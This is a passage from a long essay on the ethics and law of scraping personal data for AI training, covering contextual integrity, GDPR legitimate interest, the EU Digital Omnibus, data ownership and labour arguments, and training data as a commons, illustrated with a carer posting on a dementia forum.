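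Nissenbaum's theory is harder to apply where norms are still forming. If companies scrape for long enough, everyone will come to expect it, but it would be odd if that alone made it acceptable. She can answer that the purposes of the setting still provide a standard, but people will disagree about those purposes. Even so, her approach gives better guidance than a single verdict on all public data. It gives developers a reason to treat the biography and the forum differently, a distinction that an untargeted crawler doesn't make.

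### Solove and Hartzog's public-interest test

The American law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog also reject the idea that public data is free for the taking. *The Great Scrape* argues that scraping personal data violates nearly all the main principles of privacy law. Under those principles, companies should say why they collect data and not reuse it for other purposes, but scrapers often collect it with no specified purpose. Companies should also collect no more than they need, but scrapers take whatever they can reach. People should know who holds their data and be able to correct or delete it, which they can't do if nobody has told them who has it. Scraping also undermines websites' promises. If Mara's forum promised its members not to share their posts with third parties, the promise would mean little once any bot could take them.

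But search engines break many of the same principles. They operate without Mara's consent too, and they copy far more than any one search needs. Solove and Hartzog don't want to ban search engines, because they think a ban on all scraping would cripple the web and deprive journalists and researchers of a tool for holding companies to account. So a conflict with these principles can't be enough to make scraping wrong, and something else has to separate the acceptable cases from the rest.

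They answer that the public interest can justify scraping. They want the law to treat the scraping of personal data as a form of surveillance and require scrapers to have a legitimate basis. The law would encourage scraping that serves the public and restrict harmful or risky uses. Websites would have a duty to protect personal data from scrapers, such as by monitoring for bots and limiting how fast suspicious accounts can load pages.

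This approach has the advantage of asking what the data is for, which the human-learning argument leaves out. But it is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the same model may help a carer and a stalker. Solove and Hartzog contrast search engines, which send visitors to the sites they crawl, with other scraping, which they say benefits only the scrapers. That claim is too strong, since Mara's daily use of the chatbot suggests that users benefit too. The duty on websites could also burden a forum run by volunteers, and it might push more of the web behind logins, which Solove and Hartzog hope to avoid.

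### Legitimate interest in European law

Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR, so AI training doesn't necessarily require it, although news reports often say it does. The EDPB thinks consent would "most probably" not be available for scraping, because developers can't identify and ask everyone whose data they collect. Private developers usually rely on legitimate interest instead, which requires them to pass three tests.

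The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, so this requirement excludes few developers. The use of personal data must also be necessary, meaning that no equally effective and less intrusive method is available. A developer might fail this test if it scraped much of the internet when narrower criteria would have been enough. But it can argue that narrower criteria would not be equally effective, because a model trained on less data would be worse.

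Most of the difficulty is in the third test, which weighs the developer's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. Sensitive data and indiscriminate collection from large numbers of people count more heavily against the developer. Whether people could reasonably have expected their data to be used this way also matters. If the balance goes against the developer, the developer can add safeguards to try to change the result.

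Three of the EDPB's examples show how this might work:

- Someone uploads data to a platform that is open to everyone, doesn't prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen. They can reasonably expect developers to scrape the data for AI.
- Someone uploads data to a platform that blocks bots and states that it doesn't allow AI development with its users' data. They can't reasonably expect it.
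- A developer of a text model uses only open sources where people have "manifestly" made the content public. It respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and harmful output, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights. The balancing test is generally met.

The first two examples concern only expectations, which are one factor among several, so a warning from the platform doesn't make scraping lawful by itself. Treating the warning as something that shapes expectations is more defensible than treating it as consent, because a person who expects a use can at least plan around it, even if she never agreed to it. But a platform could weaken its users' position just by adding a sentence to its help pages.

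On a strict reading, the developer in the last example trains only on what people have published about themselves, which is much less than ordinary pretraining uses. Mara made her own feelings public when she posted, but her father didn't make his diagnosis public. People write about each other all over the web, so the developer would have to leave out much of it.

The GDPR also gives health data extra protection by prohibiting its use unless a specific exception applies, but no filter will catch every mention of an illness. The EDPB cites a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition binds search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Similar reasoning might apply to developers if they collect such data only incidentally and work to keep it out, including by filtering before collection, deleting what they find and blocking it from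 output. They should also avoid sites that by their nature contain sensitive data, as a dementia forum seems to. A developer that followed the guidelines would probably exclude Mara's posts before she asked.

European law thus accepts that something other than consent can justify training, under certain conditions. People can still object, but they have to give grounds relating to their own situation, which is probably why Meta asks for reasons on its form. The guidelines are still a consultation draft. The developer weighs the interests first, and a regulator or court reviews that decision later, if at all, so the process lacks the independent approval that an ethics board provides.

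### The Digital Omnibus dispute

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an article to the GDPR confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The article is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Member states opposed it at first, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, which reported on a draft from April 2026. The EU's data protection authorities had supported the idea on condition that it came with safeguards.

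The governments had changed their minds by October 21, when the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed a negotiating position that includes the article, now numbered 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the balancing test would remain, because it is part of the legal ground the article refers to. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all use of personal data for AI, whatever its legal ground. A training set could contain sensitive data only incidentally. Companies that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

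noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy organisation that the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded, describes the text very differently. According to noyb, the use of personal data for AI would become lawful automatically, even for people who have never been customers of an AI company and for things they typed decades ago. Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". The organisation also dismisses the safeguards the Council added, on the grounds that the GDPR already requires them.

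noyb has a point about the safeguards, since people can already object when a company relies on legitimate interest. "Automatically" seems to go too far if companies still have to pass the balancing test. The article could nevertheless affect how that test comes out. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by a federation of European teachers' unions, warns that an article naming AI could create a presumption that training is valuable to society, and so tilt the balance against the people in the data. The unions were responding to a leaked September draft without the right to object, which the Council later put back, but this worry applies to the October text too. A regulator who now has to be persuaded that a developer's interest is weighty might start by assuming it.

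Some governments also objected. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia disliked singling out one technology in a law that otherwise applies to all technologies. noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the final text, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Privacy was hardly Germany's reason, because its government had pushed for looser rules, including GDPR exemptions for some companies.

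None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and can't start negotiating with the Council and the Commission until then. Its two lead negotiators disagreed sharply in October, while working through more than 1,500 amendments. Ströbele Romero reports that Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, said she would accept no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, argued that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

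## Can personal data be owned?

European law lets Mara object to training, but the developer first decides for itself whether its interests outweigh hers. If she owned her data as she owns her bicycle, the developer would need her permission no matter how useful its model was. Some people already argue publicly as if personal data were something like property. Schrems's phrase "digital expropriation" makes literal sense only if people have property to take.

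In law, people mostly don't own their personal data. American and British courts generally refuse to treat mere facts as property. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition calls it a common misconception that drivers, phone users or manufacturers legally own the data that cars and phones generate. It says ownership would matter because an owner can enforce her rights against anyone, while a contract binds only the parties to it. A legislature could give people property in their posts, so the question is whether it would have a good reason to.

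### What an owner can do

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), an owner may use a thing, keep others away from it, let them use it, and transfer it. A longer list by the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, from 1961, also includes the right to income from the thing. A person can have some of these rights without the others. A tenant may live in a flat but can't sell it, and residents of Alaska receive a yearly dividend from the state's oil fund although none of them can stop the drilling.

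Mara's father has dementia. He, Mara and his doctor all use that fact to plan his care, and none of them needs to own it to do so. He can plausibly forbid the doctor to pass it on, but he can't forbid the neighbour who brought him home to know it. So he has some power to exclude people, though much less than he has over physical things he owns. He could also let a researcher use his records.

An outright sale is harder to make sense of. If he sold the fact as he might sell a bicycle, the buyer could stop him from mentioning it to his own daughter. People who say they are selling data are nearly always licensing it, since they still have it afterwards.

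Income from personal data currently goes to whoever holds a copy that others will pay for. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its users' posts and that the users get none of it. A law could give users a share of the money without also letting any of them block the deal, or the reverse. Anyone who argues that people can own their data therefore has to show which of these rights the argument supports.

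### The labour argument

The most familiar argument for property comes from John Locke, who thought that people own what they make because they own the work that went into it. In *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024), it becomes a case against image generators. Goetze first sets aside some other meanings of "theft". Nobody has carried off a canvas. Generators do sometimes reproduce a training image, but not often enough to make every use of them plagiarism, and though many users imitate living artists' styles, others don't. What developers steal, in Goetze's view, is creative labour:

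1. People own themselves, and so they own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials she is entitled to use owns what she makes from them.
3. Artists work on materials that are free to all, such as ideas, stories, techniques and pictures in the public domain.
4. So artists own their pictures.
5. Developers took those pictures and built models from them without the artists' consent.
6. So developers had no right to use them in that way.

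Goetze compares the developer to someone who steals a farmer's grain and bakes a cake with it. The baking is real work, but it doesn't entitle the thief to the cake. (Whether people who eat the cake share in the theft is a further question.)

Unlike the farmer, though, who has lost her grain, the artist still has her picture. Artists also routinely learn from each other's pictures without asking, so the argument seems to make them thieves too. Goetze answers that using what belongs to someone else without consent can be theft even if it deprives them of nothing, and that artists' own customs settle when consent is needed. Artists show their work knowing that other artists will learn from it, but no custom covers copying billions of pictures to train a model.

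Goetze also appeals to fairness. Locke let people take from nature only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Goetze concedes that this doesn't apply directly, because pictures don't run out, but argues that image generators still leave artists too little, by taking work from people who often earn little and enriching large technology companies. Royalties wouldn't fix this, because no artist can match a generator's speed and scale.

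The appeal to custom is the stronger of these replies, but it makes ownership less important. It closely resembles Nissenbaum's view that information should flow according to the norms of its setting. That view also protects the father's diagnosis, even though he did no work to produce it. The appeal to fairness supports a different complaint, that generators take illustrators' work, just as weavers complained that power looms took theirs. Goetze accepts that some generators could escape the charge of theft if their makers used public-domain pictures or got permission. Illustrators might still lose just as many commissions to those generators.

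Bozenhard (2026) points out in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* that the charge of theft also needs a property right that developers have violated. That right would have to let creators restrict training without stopping people from learning from one another. Bozenhard is replying to James McIntyre, who argues that a website's owner may ban AI crawlers and still let people read, just as an art gallery may ban cameras and still let visitors look.

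Bozenhard objects that this leaves creators dependent on whoever runs the gallery or the site. Few artists can dictate terms to Instagram, and Mara can't dictate them to her forum's administrator.

Bozenhard would instead base the restriction on responsibility. A novelist who borrows from another writer can explain why she did it and deserve praise or blame, but a model can't. However, developers collect the model's training data, and they can answer for their choices as well as any novelist can. Bozenhard suggests that responsibility might then be spread across too many people, but that is a reason to work out who decided what, as companies do for other products. Bozenhard also leaves open what property right the idea would support.

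### Data that took no work

Goetze thinks the argument extends to text, video and any other creative work taken without permission. That includes Mara's posts, because she chose the words and rewrote the difficult parts. But her father's illness is not the product of anyone's work, and neither is a person's birth date, face or home address.

For this kind of data, the labour argument gives ownership to the wrong people. It implies that Mara owns her account of the night her father left the house, including everything in it about him, because she wrote it. By the same reasoning, Clearview AI owns its collection of faces because it did the work of gathering them. Goetze could reply that Clearview, like the baker, has no right to a collection made from stolen material. But that assumes the people pictured already owned their faces, and labour can't explain how they came to own them.

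A 1991 US Supreme Court case shows the same pattern. After a rival publisher copied some of its listings, a telephone company claimed copyright in its directory, partly because of the work of compiling it. The Court held that effort alone doesn't create copyright. Both sides were publishers, and nobody argued that the listings belonged to the people listed. Goetze mentions the ruling and reasonably replies that an ethical argument doesn't have to match current law, but the ethical argument also leaves out the people the data is about.

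Some proposals would create new legal rights. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, for example, recommends giving copyright holders a right over AI training on their work.

### Is producing data a kind of work?

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in 2013 that companies should pay people for what they contribute online. In 2018 Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three co-authors proposed treating data as labour. In a book that same year, Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner compared producing data with "women's work", which people had also taken for granted. If they are right, the labour argument might apply to much more than paintings and forum posts.

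People usually call an activity work if it takes some effort and deserves some priority over other things. Someone who labels traffic lights in photographs for an hourly wage is working. Someone who clicks on traffic lights to prove she is human before buying concert tickets produces the same kind of label, but the task takes her five seconds and is a poor excuse for not picking up her crying baby. By this standard, Mara arguably works when she writes a careful post, but not when she scrolls past an advert.

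But ordinary judgments about what counts as work are unreliable, since for a long time they excluded housework and childcare. Another approach is to ask why the law protects workers more than people who sell steel. Most people have to sell their labour to live. A firm can usually replace a worker more easily than she can replace her job, and an employment contract leaves open much of what her employer may tell her to do. Internet users are in a similar position. Nearly all of them hand over data, a large platform loses little if one of them leaves, and its terms usually let it use the data in new ways later. So data resembles labour in the way that matters to labour law, even when producing it takes no effort.

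But this supports protections that workers have, such as minimum terms and collective bargaining, and workers don't usually own what they make. A car worker has a claim to wages and a safe factory but not to the cars. The comparison also suits Mara's chats better than her forum posts. She can withhold future chats, which the chatbot company wants, but a company that has already scraped her posts has what it wanted and would be little affected if she stopped posting.

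### How much would each person get?

Paying people for their data is popular partly because it sounds like a way to share the wealth that AI produces. In 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a "data dividend". Suppose AI companies have revenue of $100 billion a year and must pay 10% of it to the people whose data they use. If 5 billion people share that $10 billion equally, each gets $2 a year. Even if the companies paid out all their revenue, each person would get $20 a year.

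Two dollars is worth more to some people than to others, and revenue could grow. Payments could also depend on contributions, so that someone who has written thousands of posts gets more than someone who has written none. But companies would then have to work out who wrote what. Mara posted under a nickname, so a payment scheme meant to respect her claim over her data would have to collect more of it, including her real name, her bank details, and a record linking them to what she wrote about her father.

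A small payment doesn't show that any wrong was small. Mara's objection was never that the developer owed her two dollars. If the law treated the payment as the price of her permission, she might be worse off, because she would lose her grounds for objecting.

Authors have received far more. In July 2026 a US judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors and publishers whose books the company had downloaded from pirate websites. It pays about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of those books. The payment per book is about 1,500 times the imaginary dividend, but it is made only once.

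The amounts differ so much partly because the settlement covers relatively few works. A book also has a title and a known author or publisher, so a court can list the books and invite claims, but no such list exists of the people in Common Crawl.

The settlement doesn't put a price on training either, because an earlier judge in the case had ruled that training on copyrighted books wasn't illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate sites. A licensing deal is a better guide to the price of permission. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that the publisher HarperCollins licensed books for training at $5,000 each and split the money equally with the authors.

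In both cases the money follows copyright, so the people whom the books describe get nothing.

### Data as part of the person

An argument that covers the father has to start from his connection to the data instead of any work he did. The artist Karla Ortiz, whom Goetze quotes, says of her pictures, "that's my life. It feels like my identity." A person could say the same, with more reason, of a diary, a voice or a medical history. On this view, a person has a claim over some data because it is closely tied to who she is, whether or not she produced it.

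In 1982, the American legal scholar Margaret Radin argued that the law should protect property more strongly when it is tied to someone's identity. Insurance money can compensate a jeweller for a stolen ring, for example, but it can't compensate a widow for her stolen wedding ring. Copyright law in most countries already reflects a similar idea by giving authors "moral rights", including the right to be named as the author. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) explains that these rights come from a French tradition that stresses a creator's personal connection to her work. In France, an author can sell the right to print her novel but not the right to be named as its author.

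But the more closely something is tied to a person, the stranger it is to sell it. Hegel thought that people need property to develop as free persons, but that they could give up only things external to them. A citizen may decide how to vote, but she can't sell her vote. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a broad sense of property that covers anything a person's creditors could take if she went bankrupt. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' data was among the assets it sold. Few people would want a customer's own creditors to be able to take her genetic data if she went bankrupt.

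So this argument supports control of personal data but not its outright sale. It lets a voice actor grant limited permissions, such as agreeing to record one audiobook, and charge for them, but it doesn't explain why she should be able to hand over all future control of her voice. It also covers only some personal data, since an IP address or a supermarket receipt reveals little about who someone is, although a year of receipts might reveal more.

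### Shared facts, easy copies and lopsided sales

Several people often have a claim to the same fact. The father lived through the night he left the house, the neighbour brought him back, and Mara wrote about it. If Mara alone owns the story, she can license the story of her father's worst night to anyone. If all three own it and each can refuse, she needs the neighbour's permission to ask other relatives for advice. A family that falls out over a diagnosis can't sell it and divide the money, as joint owners of a house can, which weakens the defence that people already manage to own houses jointly.

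Many people can also use the same data at once, which is an objection to treating it as property. Property in bicycles makes sense partly because two people can't ride the same one to different places. A nurse and a developer can read the same post without getting in each other's way, so keeping one of them out seems to waste something useful. But scarcity isn't the only reason to let someone control a thing. An intimate photograph doesn't wear out when a million people look at it, and its subject still has good reason to stop them. Her reason is privacy, however, and a right to privacy would protect that without making the photograph her property.

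Data is also awkward to sell because it can be copied. Buyers can't judge a dataset without looking at it, and once they have looked, they may have a copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that this problem helps make brokers essential. If they are right, ownership is less likely to let individuals deal directly with developers.

Perhaps the most serious problem is that if people could sell the rights to their data, they might sign them away without realizing it. People already accept long terms of service without reading them, and a platform could add a clause transferring ownership of everything they post. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* observes that once owners can transfer their property, it may end up spread widely or concentrated in a few hands, and nobody is responsible for preventing either.

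Existing deals suggest which is more likely for data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who work at the data company Open Data Labs, looked at 24 major training-data deals and found that only 7 paid the people who had created the material. In the other 17, the money stayed with intermediaries such as Reddit, News Corp and the academic publisher Wiley. They relied on public announcements and news reports, so they may have missed private arrangements that treat creators better or worse. But the creators often already had copyright, and most of them still weren't paid.

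The law could try to prevent this by setting a minimum price or refusing to enforce transfers hidden in terms of service. People could also bargain together, as journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* did when they secured a quarter of the revenue from its AI deals through their union. These measures might work, but they would do so by limiting what each owner can agree to on her own, as labour law does to protect workers.

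Rights that nobody can sell avoid the problem more directly. Under the GDPR, Mara can withdraw her consent, ask for a copy of her data and in some cases have it deleted. She keeps these rights whatever she has agreed to. If she had sold her data outright, the buyer could tell her that she no longer had any say over it.

A person who can't sell her right to refuse can still charge a developer for permission to use her posts in one model, then refuse the next. Some people will find this limit paternalistic, because a company can make money from a poor person's data while the law stops her from selling it herself. That would be a good objection to a ban on payment, but this limit only stops her from selling permanent control. She loses the higher price a buyer might pay for that control, which seems reasonable for data about her health or her family.

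### If Mara owned her posts

Ownership would still give Mara more freedom to refuse than European law does. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* notes that an owner can decide as she likes without explaining herself to anyone, whereas under the GDPR Mara has to give grounds for her objection. If she owned her data, she wouldn't need to show that the model might repeat her father's story, or that the forum's members would write less frankly. She could refuse simply because she disliked the company.

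If the other members of Mara's forum owned their posts, they could all refuse too, for good reasons or for none, and so could the nurses, doctors and carers whose writing helps the chatbot answer her questions at night. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of a woman who owns a steel factory and may close it even if that ruins her employees and the town around it. Likewise, the chatbot might get worse at the things Mara uses it for, and she would have no complaint against anyone who refused.

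## Is training data a commons?

If everyone in a training set could refuse for any reason, a model that nearly all of them wanted might never get built. The law professor Michael Heller described a similar problem in 1998. Many shops in post-Soviet Moscow stood empty while traders sold from kiosks on the pavement outside, because many people and agencies had rights over each shop, and any one of them could keep it shut. People who want to avoid this problem with training data sometimes call the data a commons, a resource that a community shares instead of dividing it among owners.

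### Commons and open access

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. One more cow would earn its owner 100 euros but cost the group 150 euros in lost grass, or 15 euros each. The owner gains 85 euros after his share of the loss, so he adds the cow, although the group loses 50. The other nine reason the same way, and the herders keep adding cows until the grass is gone. Hardin thought that only private ownership or government control could prevent this.

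The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that had lasted for centuries without private ownership or state control. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each family send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed over the winter. Villagers voted on the rules, and the official who fined anyone over the limit kept half the fine.

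Hardin's herders had open access to their pasture, meaning that anyone could take from it and nobody governed the taking. Morrison's *Open access versus the commons* therefore calls his story a tragedy of unmanaged open access. A commons in Ostrom's sense has a defined community that makes and enforces its own rules. Her 1990 book lists eight features that long-lived commons tend to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses these features to classify AI projects, and the scraped web lacks most of them.

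Törbel's villagers knew which pastures they shared and which families could use them. The web has no such boundaries or list of members, and anyone with a crawler can take from it. Ostrom also found that what people take should suit local conditions and match what they put in, as the winter-feed rule ensured. A developer can copy a billion pages without contributing any, and an untargeted crawler collects pages regardless of local conditions.

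In a commons, most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them. On the web, site administrators decide which crawlers to refuse, and often a platform or hosting company decides for them. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 for machine-readable refusals of AI training. Depending on the country, between 15% and 78% of the refusals came from a default set by one of these companies. Most of the Czech and Slovak refusals came from a single company, Shoptet, which runs online shops for small businesses and began adding the refusal in August or September. Shop owners can change the setting, but most seem to leave it alone. Where owners have to switch a refusal on themselves, at most 2.1% do.

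Ostrom's commons also had monitors who answered to the users, penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Mara can't monitor most commercial developers, because few publish their training data. A developer whose crawler ignores robots.txt may face no penalty or may face a lawsuit, with little in between. *terms.txt* (2026) argues that robots.txt only states a preference, although people now expect it to work as a licensing system. Mara has to take any dispute to each developer separately, and then to a regulator or a court.

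The last two features are that governments let communities make their own rules and that, in large systems, small groups run their own affairs within bigger ones. EU law partly provides the first, since developers must respect a copyright holder's machine-readable refusal, but that right belongs to the copyright holder and not to a community such as Mara's forum. The second is missing because there is no larger body in which the forum could be represented. The scraped web is mostly open access, though some sites have started to restrict access.

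### Two datasets

Some AI datasets come closer to a commons. Common Voice is a collection of speech recordings run by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers read sentences aloud, other volunteers check the recordings, and anyone may use the results. LAION-5B, the image collection that the developers of Stable Diffusion used, is equally free to use, but its makers assembled it from links in Common Crawl. Here is how the two compare on Ostrom's eight features:

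| Feature | Common Voice | LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Recordings that people made for the project; anyone may join or download | A fixed list of links; the people pictured never joined |
| Taking matches giving | Volunteers give, but users needn't | Websites supply the images; users needn't give anything |
| Those affected help make the rules | Partly: volunteers add languages and sentences, but Mozilla sets the licence | No: a small team decided what to include |
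| Monitoring | Volunteers check the recordings, but hardly anyone checks their use | Outside researchers found the worst problems |
| Graduated sanctions | Almost none | Almost none |
| Cheap dispute resolution | Volunteers can turn to Mozilla | The team can remove links but has referred complaints to the host website |
| Legal recognition | Yes, through a nonprofit and a public-domain dedication | Yes, through a nonprofit |
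| Smaller groups within larger ones | Language communities within one project | No |

Garrido-Merchán considers Common Voice one of the cleanest examples of people jointly producing AI training data. That seems right about how volunteers make the dataset, but its use is closer to open access, because a company that contributed no recordings can train a product on it and charge the volunteers for the result. The volunteers knew this when they recorded their voices, however, so nobody has taken anything they didn't offer.

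LAION-5B shows that a dataset can be open to everyone without being a commons. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that it contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version the following year, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Garrido-Merchán says a genuine commons would have governed such content through monitoring and sanctions, which LAION-5B originally lacked.

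### What can run out

A developer can copy Mara's posts without removing them, whereas fish caught by one boat are gone for the others. Some writers therefore doubt that the comparison with pastures is useful. Pollock's *The Knowledge Commons is Different* accepts the analogy but argues that knowledge commons also differ fundamentally from traditional ones.

Still, people have to write the posts, moderate the forum and pay for its servers, and that work and money can run out. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) treats information as a shared resource of this kind. For training data, the most important thing that can run out is people's willingness to publish openly.

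Training could reduce the supply of public writing in several ways. Writers may post less because they resent a company that profits from their work without crediting them, or because they worry about their privacy. If a chatbot answers a daughter's question about a parent's night-time wandering, she doesn't visit a forum, where she might have stayed to answer the next person's question. Crawlers also add to the server bills of the sites they visit.

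Hardin's reasoning about the extra cow then applies to the web. A developer that scrapes one more forum gets all the benefit of the text, while any loss of openness is shared by every developer and reader. It would gain little by holding back unless its competitors did too.

### Are people closing the web?

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how far websites were restricting the use of their content for AI. They studied the websites behind three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Their sample of about 14,000 domains combined the 3,950 that supplied the most text with 10,000 drawn at random. They used the Internet Archive's saved copies to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

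"Consent in Crisis", a study of the training datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, counted text as restricted if the source site's robots.txt file completely blocked at least one crawler on a list of those run by AI developers and web archives. By that measure, about 1% of the text in the three datasets was restricted in mid-2023 and between 5% and 7% in April 2024. For the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites accounted for much of the change. Terms of service restricted far more text, including about 45% of C4, although most crawlers don't read them.

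The measure is broad, since it counts a site that blocked only OpenAI the same as one that blocked everyone. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9% of the text blocked OpenAI and sites with 4.1% blocked Meta. Sites' robots.txt files also often conflicted with their terms of service. Even so, a rise this steep in one year is hard to explain except as a reaction to AI companies.

Later studies count websites instead of text, so their figures don't extend the earlier trend. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that in late summer 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. IPTC, a news industry standards body, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that about half of the 504 publishers it surveyed block at least one AI crawler.

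Ordinary websites seldom refuse. In Lawenda's five countries, the share refusing ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. These figures are probably too low, because the lists came from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.3% refused, compared with 2.9% on the Slovak list. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.2% of 569 young software and finance companies, whose websites exist to attract customers, blocked a training crawler.

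Most of the web is still open to crawlers, but many of the sites with the most valuable text are not. The loss is visible in FineWeb, a training dataset made by cleaning Common Crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared its 2020 and 2025 releases and found that text from news outlets rated highly for factual accuracy fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of the total. But the closures haven't made the data worse in every respect, because the share of FineWeb that a model rated as educational has risen slightly since 2022.

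These counts are an imperfect guide to people's willingness to publish. A site that blocks crawlers may still be open to human readers, and the owner of a shop that refuses through Shoptet's default may never have thought about it. Robots.txt files also don't record the more serious loss, which would be posts that people move behind a login or never write. When open access leads sites to block crawlers, people who never took too much are shut out too. They include researchers, who have used Common Crawl in more than 10,000 articles, according to Longpre and colleagues.

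### Why treat it as shared?

The best reason to treat training data as shared is that people jointly produce much of what a model learns. Mara learned from other members to call her father's evening confusion "sundowning", and doctors had described it long before any of them did. If she claimed the phrase, or the advice that usually goes with it, she would be claiming other people's work along with her own.

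She also couldn't build a language model by herself. Someone who wrote a thousand words every day for fifty years would produce about 18 million words, and developers train models on trillions. Almost all the value comes from combining many people's writing. If each contributor could veto the combination, as the rights-holders of Moscow could veto a shop, they could all lose something that none of them could make alone. Those who benefit most from a free or cheap chatbot, such as a carer who can't afford advice, might lose the most.

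This is a good argument against giving each person complete control over general patterns in language, but it doesn't follow that a company may take the combination for itself. If many people produced something together, they all seem to have some claim to share in its benefits and have a say in its use. Open access gives them roughly the opposite. The argument also doesn't cover the personal details in the data. English speakers together produced the word "sundowning", but not the events of the night Mara's father left the house in his slippers.

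### Two ways of giving something back

Longpre and colleagues call the web AI's "data commons". In April 2025 Creative Commons, the nonprofit whose licences let people share their work freely, said that AI companies lacked reciprocity. It thinks those who benefit from the commons and can give something back should do so in a way that suits the community. It rejects any compulsory one-to-one exchange, so a student who reads Wikipedia doesn't have to write an article. It suggests that companies credit sources, fund open infrastructure, help build shared datasets, release model parameters and let data holders signal their preferences about training.

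The value would thus return mostly in kind, and to the commons instead of to individuals. Mara might get a better-funded forum or a model that anyone could run, but no payment. Releasing such a model could conflict with privacy, because the developer can't filter what other people's copies produce. The proposal also depends on goodwill. Creative Commons says that its planned preference signals, like its licences, are meant for well-meaning users, and the developers who worry Mara most may not be among them.

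*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national public data trust, whose trustees would manage training data on the public's behalf. The trust would scrape the web itself and collect the ratings that paid workers give to models' answers. Commercial developers would get their data from the trust, which would check that they used nothing else. In return, they would pay a share of their revenue and might have to accept conditions such as regular audits.

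The money would go into funds that support the people who maintain the commons. Chan and colleagues compare this to a Canadian levy on blank cassettes and CDs that pays musicians. An artists' fund could give grants to illustrators, and the payments would grow as AI companies earned more. Nobody would have to work out who wrote what, and the funds could pay for many forum servers and moderators with money that would come to a couple of dollars each if divided among everyone.

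The trust would have several of the features Ostrom described, including monitors and a rule that links taking to giving. But it would scrape Mara's posts without asking her, just as companies do now, and one public body would hold an enormous amount of personal data. Her say would depend on how the government chose the trustees. Chan and colleagues want a board with diverse perspectives that reports to the legislature, but they leave the details for later. The trust would also need a way to stop developers from scraping data themselves, which would probably require legislation, and from turning to data generated by other models.

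### Are people like fish?

Unlike a stock of fish, some data about people can humiliate them or put them in danger if others learn it. A critic could say that calling such data a resource already assumes that somebody is entitled to harvest it, which is the assumption the companies need. Pooling it for the public good wouldn't help Mara's father if his diagnosis should never have gone into the pool.

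A defender can reply that commons have rules because careless use harms people. Common Voice, for example, asks people who download its recordings to agree not to try to identify the speakers. A commons can also exclude some things altogether. Under Indigenous data governance, a community may restrict even data that others could use freely.

This reply shows only that a commons can protect privacy. If the members voted to include medical histories to make the model more useful, they would have followed Ostrom's principles and still wronged the father. Treating data as a commons therefore makes sense only if people keep some rights that no majority can take away. Those rights make the pool smaller than its supporters might like, but it still contains most of what a model needs to write English or explain a disease.

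Another complaint is that AI companies appeal to shared knowledge when they collect data and to property when they sell the results. Vincent, a computer scientist who writes a newsletter about data, points out that the companies object to "model stealing", in which a competitor trains on their models' outputs. They can answer that they put a great deal of work and computing power into those models, while a competitor that copies them puts in much less. But Mara and the other members put work into the forum too. If work entitles the companies to set terms for others, it's hard to see why the forum can't set terms for the companies. This is an objection to the companies' behavior more than to the idea of a commons, since a real commons would bind them as well.

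### Whose commons?

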